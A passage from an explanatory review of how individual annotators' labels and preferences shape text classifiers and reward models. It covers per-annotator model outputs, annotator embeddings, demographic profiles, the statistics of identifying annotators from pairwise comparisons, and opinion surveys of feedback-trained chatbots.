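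Even a simple tendency takes many labels to measure. If an annotator calls 30% of posts offensive, estimating that rate from 22 labels gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and using 100 labels reduces it to under five. Learning which kinds of post the annotator is strict about takes many more, because each kind makes up only a fraction of the posts the annotator labels.

### One output per annotator

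Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave one model a separate output for each annotator. A shared text model, BERT-base, turns a post $x$ into a list of 768 numbers, $h(x)$. Each annotator $a$ then has a small layer of their own, which for a yes-or-no label amounts to

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x, a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_a^\top h(x) + b_a)}}.$$

Training fits each annotator's weights $w_a$ and constant $b_a$ to that annotator's labels only, and the shared text model to everyone's. It uses an annotator's output only for posts that person labeled.

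Suppose Ana and another annotator, Ruth, are both white women in their fifties with a college degree. They agree about which comments are worse, so they have the same $w_a$, and $w_a^\top h(x)$ is 3 for "You're a moron" and 0.5 for "What a daft question". Ana's constant is 0, and Ruth's is −1 because she objects only to stronger language. The model gives a 95% probability that Ana will call the first comment offensive and an 88% probability that Ruth will. For the second comment, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, so the model predicts different labels for the two women. A model given only their demographic profiles would have to make the same prediction for both, so it would be wrong about one of them if they did disagree.

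Ruth's lower constant, $b_a$, reflects a tendency that affects her judgment of every comment. If she differed from Ana only in her reaction to jokes about religion, the difference would be in $w_a$, which is harder to learn because it consists of 768 numbers rather than one.

Davani and colleagues tested this design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, averaging about 4,800 posts each. The majority vote of the 18 outputs on new posts matched the annotators' majority label with an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models reached 0.535 and took seven times as long to train. The individual outputs predicted their own annotators' labels with an F1 of 0.632, but Davani and colleagues didn't test the ordinary model on that task, so this figure doesn't show how much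 knowing the annotator helps.

The results were mixed on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments in which 82 annotators marked emotions. The separate outputs did better than the ordinary model for joy and sadness and worse for anger, disgust, fear and surprise, but the two models' scores overlapped across runs. Some annotators had supplied very few examples. Annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of comments on average, so someone with 100 labels would have contributed fewer than two cases of it. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the separate outputs scored higher for four emotions, by less than 0.01 each.

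The outputs also differed more on posts that divided the human annotators. A separate model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text did about as well, so the pattern in the outputs doesn't show that the first model could predict who would dissent.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per group, which gives each output more data. The method outperformed both majority voting and models of individual annotators, which suggests that several annotators often share the labeling patterns that an output trained on one of them would learn.

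### A learned vector for each annotator

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, put the annotator into the model's input instead. Each annotator has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model, so that it comes to contain whatever helps to predict that person's labels. The model adds this vector, $v_a$, to $e_0$, the vector at the start of the text that it uses to make its prediction:

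$$e_0' = e_0 + \alpha\, v_a, \qquad \alpha = (W_s s)^\top (W_a v_a)$$

Here $s$ is the average of the text's word vectors, and $W_s$ and $W_a$ are matrices the model learns. Because $\alpha$ depends on both the text and the annotator, the annotator's identity can matter a lot for one text and hardly at all for another.

Deng and colleagues also tried a label-history vector. The model learns one vector for each possible label and averages them over the annotator's other labels. If Ruth called 20% of the other posts she labeled offensive, her label-history vector is 0.2 times the vector for "offensive" plus 0.8 times the vector for "not offensive". The result reflects how often she uses each label but not which posts she found offensive.

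The table gives the percentage of individual annotators' labels that BERT-base predicted correctly on eight datasets. The third and fourth columns show baselines that ignore the text and always predict the most common label, either across the whole pool or for that annotator.

| Dataset | Annotators | Pool's usual label | Annotator's usual label | Text only | Text and annotator vector | Text and label history |
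|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Humor (which text is funnier) | 1,059 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| CommitmentBank (what a text implies) | 496 | 18.3 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 |
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
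| Friends QIA (indirect answers) | 3 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| Pejorative (insulting words) | 3 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 65.3 |

The annotator vector raised accuracy by 13 points on Sentiment, by three to seven points on GoEmotions, Humor and CommitmentBank, and by less than one point on MultiDomain Agreement and HS-Brexit. Accuracy fell on the other two datasets, including Friends QIA, whose annotators disagreed on only four of about 5,600 items, which left almost nothing for a model to learn about them.

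One of the Sentiment texts is about discrimination against older people. On a scale from −2 to 2, four annotators rated it −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four, which matched one annotator's rating. With both vectors added, the model matched three.

The gains depended on the text model. With RoBERTa-large instead of BERT-base, the annotator vector lowered accuracy on Humor by more than two points and made almost no difference on CommitmentBank. The gains also depended on how the identifier entered the model. When Deng and colleagues wrote it in front of the text, as Geva and colleagues had done with written examples, BERT-base became less accurate on all eight datasets.

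### General tendencies and reactions to content

On Sentiment, always guessing the annotator's usual label was more accurate than predicting from the text without knowing who the annotator was (49.5% against 47.1%). The annotator vector generally helped most where annotators' usual labels differed. Guessing each annotator's usual label instead of the pool's raised accuracy by 12 points on Sentiment and by four to seven points on GoEmotions, Humor and CommitmentBank. It didn't raise accuracy on the other four datasets, where the annotator vector also helped little or not at all.

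The label-history vector is a more direct test because it records only how often a person uses each label. It did better than the annotator vector on Sentiment and MultiDomain Agreement, and about as well on CommitmentBank. On GoEmotions and Humor, the annotator vector was about 1.5 points better. Deng and colleagues suggest that emotion and humour are more personal, and the extra accuracy could come from reactions to particular content, such as a liking for puns. But a learned vector can miss even a general tendency. With RoBERTa-base on Sentiment, the label-history vector raised accuracy by 14 points, while the annotator vector lowered it slightly.

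These models may have learned mostly how often each person uses each label. Those frequencies can help distinguish a few people, such as VariErr's four annotators, who differed in how often they chose "neutral". They would help less among a thousand annotators, many of whom would use the labels in nearly the same proportions.

### Adding demographic profiles

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose 60% of women and 52% of men would call a post toxic. The best guess for any woman or man is "toxic", so knowing the annotator's gender doesn't make the guess more accurate.

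*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model that already has a separate output for each annotator. The researchers used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. They inserted a layer for each demographic group between the shared text model and the individual outputs, so that all women's labels, for example, would train the same layer. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time. As a control, they trained models with annotators assigned to groups at random.

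The group layers made no significant difference. For women's labels, the F1 averaged over the toxic and non-toxic categories was 0.622 without group layers, 0.623 with real groups and 0.624 with random groups, which served as a control. For annotators aged 18 to 24, it rose from 0.594 without group layers to 0.604 with real groups and 0.605 with random ones, so the increase is not evidence of an effect of age.

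Each person had supplied only about 22 labels, with about 17 available for training. If demographics could make up for a lack of individual data, they should have helped here. But the dataset covers toxicity in general, and group differences may matter more for posts about the groups themselves. Such posts were overrepresented among the comments on which Goyal and colleagues' annotator pools disagreed. Single attributes may also be too coarse, since what gender predicts could depend on education.

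In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed that second objection by giving the model all of a person's attributes together. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, using five datasets that covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received either the text alone or the text preceded by the annotator's identifier, by the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or by both. They trained each version 30 times.

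For new texts labeled by annotators seen in training, the demographic profile improved predictions a little in all five datasets, and the identifier improved them much more. Adding the profile to the identifier made no substantial difference. In a smaller test on two of the datasets, Mistral 7B also improved more with the identifier than with the profile. These models could use an identifier placed before the text, unlike BERT-base in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

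Even the small gain from profiles seems to have come largely from identifying individuals. In the intimacy dataset, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less, so his profile was enough to identify him. Orlikowski and colleagues found the largest gains for annotators with unique profiles and no consistent gain for those with common ones. They acknowledge that people with rare profiles might also have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly.

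Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made them worse than those of a text-only model. Orlikowski and colleagues do not explain the conflict, but suggest looking at differences between the datasets and the models.

### The Learning With Disagreements task

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, organised by Leonardelli and colleagues, compared several methods on the same four datasets. In one of its two tasks, teams had to predict each annotator's label. Two of the datasets were VariErr and the paraphrase dataset that Chen and colleagues call R2. The other two were larger and included one in which 872 people rated sarcasm from 1 to 6 and one in which 506 people judged whether replies in nine languages were ironic.

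The winning team fine-tuned a large language model and put as many of the annotator's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. Its sarcasm predictions were off by 15.6% of the scale on average, against 23.9% for always choosing the most common rating. For irony, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, against 31.6% for always choosing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of knowing the annotator from that of reading the text. The results for VariErr and R2 don't measure what labels alone reveal, because the three leading systems also used the annotators' explanations.

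When the winning team removed parts of its system, it found that the annotator's earlier labels had brought large gains and the demographic information almost none. The second-placed team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) also relied on examples of each annotator's earlier work, ten per person.

Another team did report that demographics helped its RoBERTa model, especially nationality and ethnicity. Only the irony dataset recorded ethnicity, and the team's 31.1% error rate on it tied with the baseline in the official ranking. A third team found that annotator information helped more in datasets with few annotators. In a group of four people, age or nationality alone can identify someone, so this could be the same effect as with the unique profiles.

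### Annotators the model has never seen

All the annotators in the competition's test sets also appeared in its training data. The identifier's advantage disappears with new annotators. When Deng and colleagues split the data by annotator, adding the vectors left BERT-base's accuracy about the same or slightly lower on four of the five large datasets. On Sentiment, where the annotator vector had brought its largest gain, accuracy fell from 43.9% without vectors to 40.8% with the annotator vector and 37.0% with the label-history vector.

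Unlike an identifier, a demographic profile could help a model predict the labels of an annotator who wasn't in its training data, because the model has trained on other people of the same age, gender, race and education. But in the 2025 study, Orlikowski and colleagues found that profiles brought only negligible gains for new annotators on all five datasets. If the model had learned how women in their fifties tend to judge offensiveness, the profile should have improved its predictions for new annotators in that group.

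### When the identifier is gone

A classifier trained on aggregated labels normally receives no annotator identifiers. In Geva and colleagues' datasets, a model could sometimes identify annotators from the text they wrote, but someone who only labels a text doesn't change its wording. The classifier therefore usually has no information about whose judgment to predict, and its predictions average over individual tendencies.

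Deng and colleagues' text-only models come close to this situation, because they were trained on individual labels without information about who gave them. If they had learned particular annotators' habits, they should have predicted those annotators' labels better than new annotators' labels. On four of the five large datasets, accuracy was nearly the same for the two groups, for example 75.1% and 74.9% on MultiDomain Agreement. On Sentiment, accuracy was about three points lower for new annotators, but the model tested on them also had over a quarter fewer training labels.

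Majority voting weakens individual influence further. Suppose Ana calls 62% of borderline comments offensive, 39 other annotators each call 38% of them offensive, and three randomly chosen annotators judge each comment. The majority label is "offensive" for about 32% of the comments Ana doesn't judge and 44% of those she does. Since she judges only 7.5% of the comments, the overall rate rises by less than one percentage point. The extra "offensive" labels fall on comments that are no different from the rest, so they act as noise in training. The model could learn a pattern from them only if Ana had judged a particular kind of comment more often than the others had.

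## Pairwise preferences: what a reward model keeps of each annotator

An annotator's choice between two chatbot replies depends mostly on the replies. The annotator's own taste shifts the odds slightly, and one choice isn't enough to measure that shift. Recognising annotators from their comparisons, or finding their influence in a reward model, therefore depends on small differences that add up over many choices.

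### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose Ana chooses the longer of two responses 70% of the time, and Ben chooses it 50% of the time. One of them, we don't know which, chooses a longer response. Ana is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely as Ben to do this, so the choice multiplies the odds in her favour by 1.4. Choosing the shorter response multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the annotator really is Ana, the average evidence from one comparison is

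$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the KL divergence between the two annotators' choices, the same measure that appears in the bounds for the likelihood test. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, or about 36 comparisons on average. But in about 9% of sets of 36 comparisons, Ana would choose the longer response so rarely that the evidence would favour Ben.

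Picking Ana out of a pool is harder. If the other 39 annotators in the pool all chose like Ben, the odds would start at 1 to 39 and reach 20 to 1 after about 81 comparisons. If one of the others liked long responses as much as Ana does, no number of comparisons could separate the two by length alone.

These figures also assume the responses are equally good. Suppose the longer one is so much better that Ben would choose it 95% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding Ana's taste for length raises that to 98%. Each comparison now gives only about 0.01 nats of evidence, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 300 comparisons. A choice between a good response and a bad one reveals little about the annotator, because almost everyone chooses the good one. If both responses have the same length, the choice reveals nothing about a taste for length.

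### What pooling removes

Suppose Ana now chooses the longer response 90% of the time and Ben 30%, each makes half of the comparisons, and the reward model trains on them without identifiers. The longer response wins 60% of them. If the reward model gives longer responses a lead of $d$, it predicts that they win with probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and its average training loss is

$$-\sum_a w_a\big[p_a \ln\sigma(d) + (1-p_a)\ln(1-\sigma(d))\big] = -\big[\bar p\,\ln\sigma(d) + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\sigma(d))\big].$$

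Here $p_a$ is how often annotator $a$ chooses the longer response, $w_a$ is that annotator's share of the comparisons, and $\bar p = \sum_a w_a p_a$ is the average. The right-hand side depends on the individual rates only through this average. Two annotators with equal shares and rates of 90% and 30% therefore give the same loss as two who both choose the longer response 60% of the time, and the best lead is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ for both pools.

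A researcher with annotator identifiers could still tell these pools apart. Two choices by the same annotator would both favour the longer response $(0.9^2 + 0.3^2)/2 = 45\%$ of the time in the first pool and $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the time in the second. A ranking of several responses also shows which choices came from the same person, but the Bradley-Terry loss scores each pair separately and does not use that information.

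Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, studied how pooling affects the trained model. They first prove a result about a single annotator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With enough comparisons covering all the possible outputs, the best reward model satisfies

$$e^{r(x)} \propto p^*(x),$$

where $p^*(x)$ is the distribution of outputs that the annotator implicitly favours. So a reward model can in principle contain a complete record of one person's taste, provided that it learns from that person alone.

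They then simulated two annotators comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. The dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, and the resulting model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. An example with three temperatures shows why. The first annotator prefers iced to lukewarm and lukewarm to hot, and the second has the opposite order. If each makes half of the comparisons, every temperature wins half of the time, so lukewarm gets the same score as iced and hot.

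Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used the two as simulated annotators that favoured sentences like those in their training data. A third model then learned from 32,768 comparisons, each made by one of the two annotators, chosen at random. It produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of the first two models did. In a second version, a single simulated annotator favoured both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the model learned to produce both lengths. The medium-length sentences in the first version therefore came from treating two annotators as one.

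The pooled model's behaviour depends on who its annotators were, but it resembles neither of them, so a test for resemblance to an individual would miss the effect. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without identifiers, but the same method failed on the sentences. The simulated annotators had opposite tastes. Human annotators agree about much more, so pooling their comparisons would probably distort the model less.

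### InstructGPT's test with unfamiliar annotators

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well InstructGPT's reward models predict the choices of new annotators. They split their annotators into five groups, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4) and those of new annotators with 69.6% (±0.9).

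Guessing would be right half of the time, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing. Most of what they had learned also applied to people outside the training set. Ouyang and colleagues also asked new annotators to compare the finished language models, and these annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the original ones did. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-3 failed to follow instructions more often, and almost anyone would prefer a model that followed them.

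The annotators could still have left traces despite the small gap. All five groups came from the same pool, so a taste that every contractor shared would carry over fully to the group left out, and this test can't detect that kind of pool-wide trace. The result is also an average over groups of about eight people, which could hide one person whose choices the reward models predicted badly.

The gap also does not show that the reward models learned individual tastes. A reward model that isn't given annotator identifiers fits the average of its annotators, and each of the 32 or so contractors in a training set moves that average only slightly. Individual taste alone would probably produce a gap much smaller than 2.8 points. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of prompt, making the new annotators' prompts less familiar to the models as well. If the 72.4% includes comparisons from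 the training set, memorisation would also explain part of the gap. To separate these explanations, familiar and new annotators would have to judge the same new prompts.

### The tastes in seven preference datasets

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for the tastes a reward model could have learned, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. For each pair, they subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network rebuilds its input from a few active features, here about four of 32 for each pair. A language model described each feature in words from examples, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

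The features account for much of what a reward model can predict. Their average AUROC across the datasets was 67%, compared with 77% for a reward model fine-tuned on the comparisons. They also matched many of the reasons annotators gave. In the Community Alignment dataset, 60% of written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, while 33% matched one of four inactive features chosen at random.

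| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM (conversations about contested topics) | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
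| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

The same feature can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. However, the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so these differences may not come from the people who judged the responses.

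The sustainability result shows the risk of inferring annotators' beliefs from their choices. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it had little to do with the question.

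The responses that annotators compare also limit which preferences can appear in the data. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and often differed in tone or in whether they answered the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model told to write four responses reflecting diverse values, so they differed more in content and less in style. An annotator's strong preference for a formal tone would therefore leave little sign in Community Alignment.

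Another experiment shows that a small part of a reward model's training data can shape which answers it scores highly. LMArena's users often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal, and a reward model trained on their choices scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%. The data came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. Movva and colleagues then switched the preferred answer in the 1,000 comparisons where the preference for unsafe answers was strongest. The new reward model scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on tests of other abilities.

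This experiment changed only the choices, not who made them, so it isn't evidence that any particular user left a trace. But it suggests that if Ana alone judged the questions about neighbours, her taste might affect the reward model after relatively few comparisons.

### A separate weight for each annotator

Community Alignment includes annotator identifiers, which allowed Movva and colleagues to estimate how differently people react to each feature. They modelled annotator $a$'s probability of choosing the first response as

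$$P = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\, \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

In this formula, $z_j$ is the number of standard deviations by which the first response shows feature $j$ more strongly than the second, and $\ell$ is their difference in length. Annotator $a$'s taste for the feature is $\beta_{j,a}$, the average taste is $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ measures how much annotators vary around that average.

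Annotators disagreed most about prose versus lists, with $\beta_j = -0.37$ and a spread of $\tau_j = 0.42$. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. The next largest spread was 0.22, for several features, and the smallest was 0.07. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis on two separate halves of the annotators, the features came out in a similar order (rank correlation 0.77).

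These spreads suggest that the example of Ana and Ben was realistic. Suppose one annotator's taste for prose is one standard deviation above the average and another's is one below. If a response is one standard deviation more prose-like than its rival and otherwise equal, the first annotator would choose it 51% of the time and the second 31%. Each comparison therefore gives about 0.09 nats of evidence about which of the two made the choice, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 35 comparisons. It takes about 125 for the next most divisive feature and over 1,200 for the least divisive. Combining features would reduce these numbers, but only a few features are active in any one pair.

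Movva and colleagues also tested whether an annotator's taste for prose or lists helps predict later choices. They fitted a general model to the less active annotators, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active ones to adjust that person's weight for this one feature. The adjustment raised the AUROC by up to 1.1% on the same person's remaining conversations.

The gain is small but statistically significant, which is evidence that an annotator's taste in formatting carries over from one conversation to another. Age groups also differed significantly on this feature, so part of the gain may come from tastes that people of similar age share. The researchers ran the test on only one dataset, and methods that adjust more than one weight might produce a larger gain. The test also required knowing which annotator made each choice, information a reward model normally doesn't have.

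### When the same person judges differently

All these calculations assume that Ana has a settled taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't. In PRISM, which also includes ratings from 1 to 100, the researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges where the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A wider count gives an inconsistency rate of 55%, but it appears to match only the prompts, and annotators have good reason to rate different responses differently.

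Inconsistency makes annotators harder to recognise. If Ana chose at random in a fifth of her comparisons, she would pick the longer response 66% of the time instead of 70%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would then take 57 comparisons instead of 36. But these data are ratings, and an annotator whose ratings drift may still choose consistently between two responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether some people are generally more inconsistent than others. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For each annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across themes.

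Demographic, political and psychological characteristics hardly predicted this ratio. In a statistical model that included them, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance (0.036) and differences between annotators for 11% (0.008). Neither accounted for the rest (0.026). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is "not a stable individual trait that can be predicted ex ante".

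They have good evidence that it is hard to predict, but less evidence that it is unstable. A trait can be stable without depending on age or politics, and testing its stability requires measuring the same people at different times. The annotator's share of the variance is also small but not zero. The ratio is an imperfect measure because one theme can include both mild and extreme prompts, which even a perfectly consistent person would rate differently.

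Removing inconsistent annotators would also change the views in the dataset. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Drawing simulated panels of five from only this half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. A developer who filters for consistency could therefore create a pool trace of stricter judgments.

### Taste or working conditions?

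Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate annotators' lasting characteristics, such as their beliefs, from conditions that affect their attention and emotions while they work, such as fatigue or distress. If $p_s$ is the probability that an annotator in state $s$ prefers response $y$ to $y'$, the reward model learns from an average over the states in the data:

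$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

This has the same form as the average over annotators. If one person chose the longer response 90% of the time when rested and 30% when tired, and worked equally often in each state, the reward model would get the same 60% from them as from Ana and Ben together.

If annotators' states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but not if working conditions push everyone in the same direction. Suppose weeks of reading distressing material lead a whole team to prefer warm, reassuring replies. The annotators would still agree, so checks on agreement wouldn't reveal the shift, and the reward model would learn a preference that none of them had before the project.

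Shared conditions also make a large pool less useful. If any two annotators' errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ annotators is only as effective as averaging $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 40 annotators and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight independent annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework, make five predictions and plan a pilot study, but report no data of their own. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label or moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot replies. Still, anyone claiming to have found an individual trace needs to rule out strain as the explanation. If Ana always works at the end of a night shift, her identifier reflects her fatigue as well as her taste, and only comparisons she makes at other times could separate the two.

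### Positions in place of identifiers

HelpSteer2 lists several annotations for each item but not who made them, so Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used each annotation's position in the list as a substitute for an annotator identifier. They treated all first-position annotations as one annotator's work, all second-position annotations as another's, and so on for six positions. They then estimated each position's reliability from how well its choices matched a consensus inferred from all the annotations.

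The estimates ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The first three positions had higher average scores that varied less, the fourth and fifth had larger gaps between the scores of the two responses, and the sixth had the smallest gaps.

Huang and colleagues state that the positions are not meant to recover the real annotators, although these patterns could look like the habits of six people. Such patterns can arise without any difference between people. Suppose three annotators take turns at being the most generous, and the software always stores the highest score first. The "first annotator" would look lenient throughout the dataset, although no real person was consistently the most generous. The number of annotations per item also varies in HelpSteer2. If the later positions exist mainly for items on which the first few annotators disagreed, those positions would look different whoever filled them.

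The positions seemed to help with training. Huang and colleagues used the reliability estimates to choose and weight the preference pairs for Llama 3 8B. The model's length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark rose from 28.8% with ordinary direct preference optimisation to 31.8%. However, their method also classed 32% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, and left the ties out of training. Dropping these pairs might have helped even if the positions were meaningless. Repeating the experiment with the annotations shuffled within each item would show whether the gain depends on the positions.

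Huang and colleagues also used MultiPref, which has real identifiers for 227 annotators, so each reliability estimate there belongs to a person. But the lowest estimates were mainly for people who had made too few comparisons to give a stable result. A low estimate can also reflect unusual taste, because the method measures reliability by agreement with the consensus. If Ana prefers short replies and most other annotators prefer long ones, the method will tend to rate her as unreliable and reduce her influence on the model.

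## Opinion surveys of feedback-trained models and the groups they match

Movva and colleagues could look for annotators' tastes in the comparisons themselves. For most commercial chatbots, nobody outside the company has those comparisons, so researchers give the finished model an opinion survey and look for the group of people whose answers it matches best. These surveys are a main source of the claim that chatbots trained on human feedback hold the opinions of educated liberals. They measure opinion alignment, which isn't in itself evidence that annotators' identities left a trace in the model.

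### Giving a language model a Pew survey

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Thousands of people answered each poll, and the questions covered subjects such as guns, privacy, gender and trust in science. Pew also recorded respondents' personal characteristics, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered, including Democrats, widowed people and people with postgraduate degrees. They then put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had been trained further in ways meant to make them follow people's wishes.

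The researchers list the options as A, B, C and so on, and record the probability the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text, instead of having it write an answer. They leave out the option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution they can compare with a group's answers.

Most of the questions have options in a natural order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", for example. The comparison therefore needs to treat neighbouring options as more alike than distant ones. The Wasserstein distance $W$ does this by measuring how many steps, on average, the answers in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. With $N_q$ ordered options for question $q$, the alignment of two distributions over a set of questions $Q$ is

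$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N_q - 1}\right), \qquad W = \sum_{k=1}^{N_q-1} |F_1(k) - F_2(k)|,$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or earlier. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 if everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last.

In one survey question, Pew asks people how well they understand what companies do with data about them. Suppose a group answers as in the second column below, and three imaginary models answer as in the other columns.

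| Answer | Group | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Some | 30% | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Very little | 20% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Nothing | 10% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| Alignment with the group | | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For Model 1, the running totals are 25%, 50% and 75%, compared with 40%, 70% and 90% for the group. The differences add up to 0.5, so the alignment is $1 - 0.5/3 \approx 0.83$.

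The score measures how well a model reproduces the whole spread of a group's answers, so a model can agree with most of the group and still score badly. Model 1, which spreads its answers evenly and expresses no opinion, scores highest. Model 2, which always gives the group's most common answer, scores no better than Model 3, which has the group's answers in reverse.

### The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthier groups

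None of the nine models matched the American public's opinions well. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

The base models' answers best matched those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models tended to match those of liberals, more educated people, people with high incomes and people without a religion. Santurkar and colleagues give scores for every group, and the table compares OpenAI's large base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, the newest of its feedback-trained models in the survey.

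| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | −0.095 |
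| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | −0.072 |

The model's fit got worse for every group. It ended up better for liberals than for very conservative people because it fell by about half as much for liberals. The gap of 0.06 between the two groups is small. On a four-option question, the model's answers are, on average, about a fifth of a step further from those of very conservative people than from those of liberals.

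Much of the general fall occurs because text-davinci-003 typically gives one option a probability above 99%, while people in any group disagree. Even the best single answer to the example question above, "some", would score only 0.73. The lower score for liberals therefore doesn't mean that the model's answers became less liberal. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answer on contentious topics, instead of the full range of answers, it came close to liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which they describe as close to a caricature of these groups.

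The lean also varies by topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best. For a typical characteristic, such as income or ideology, the group the model matched best overall was also its best match on only 57.5% of topics.

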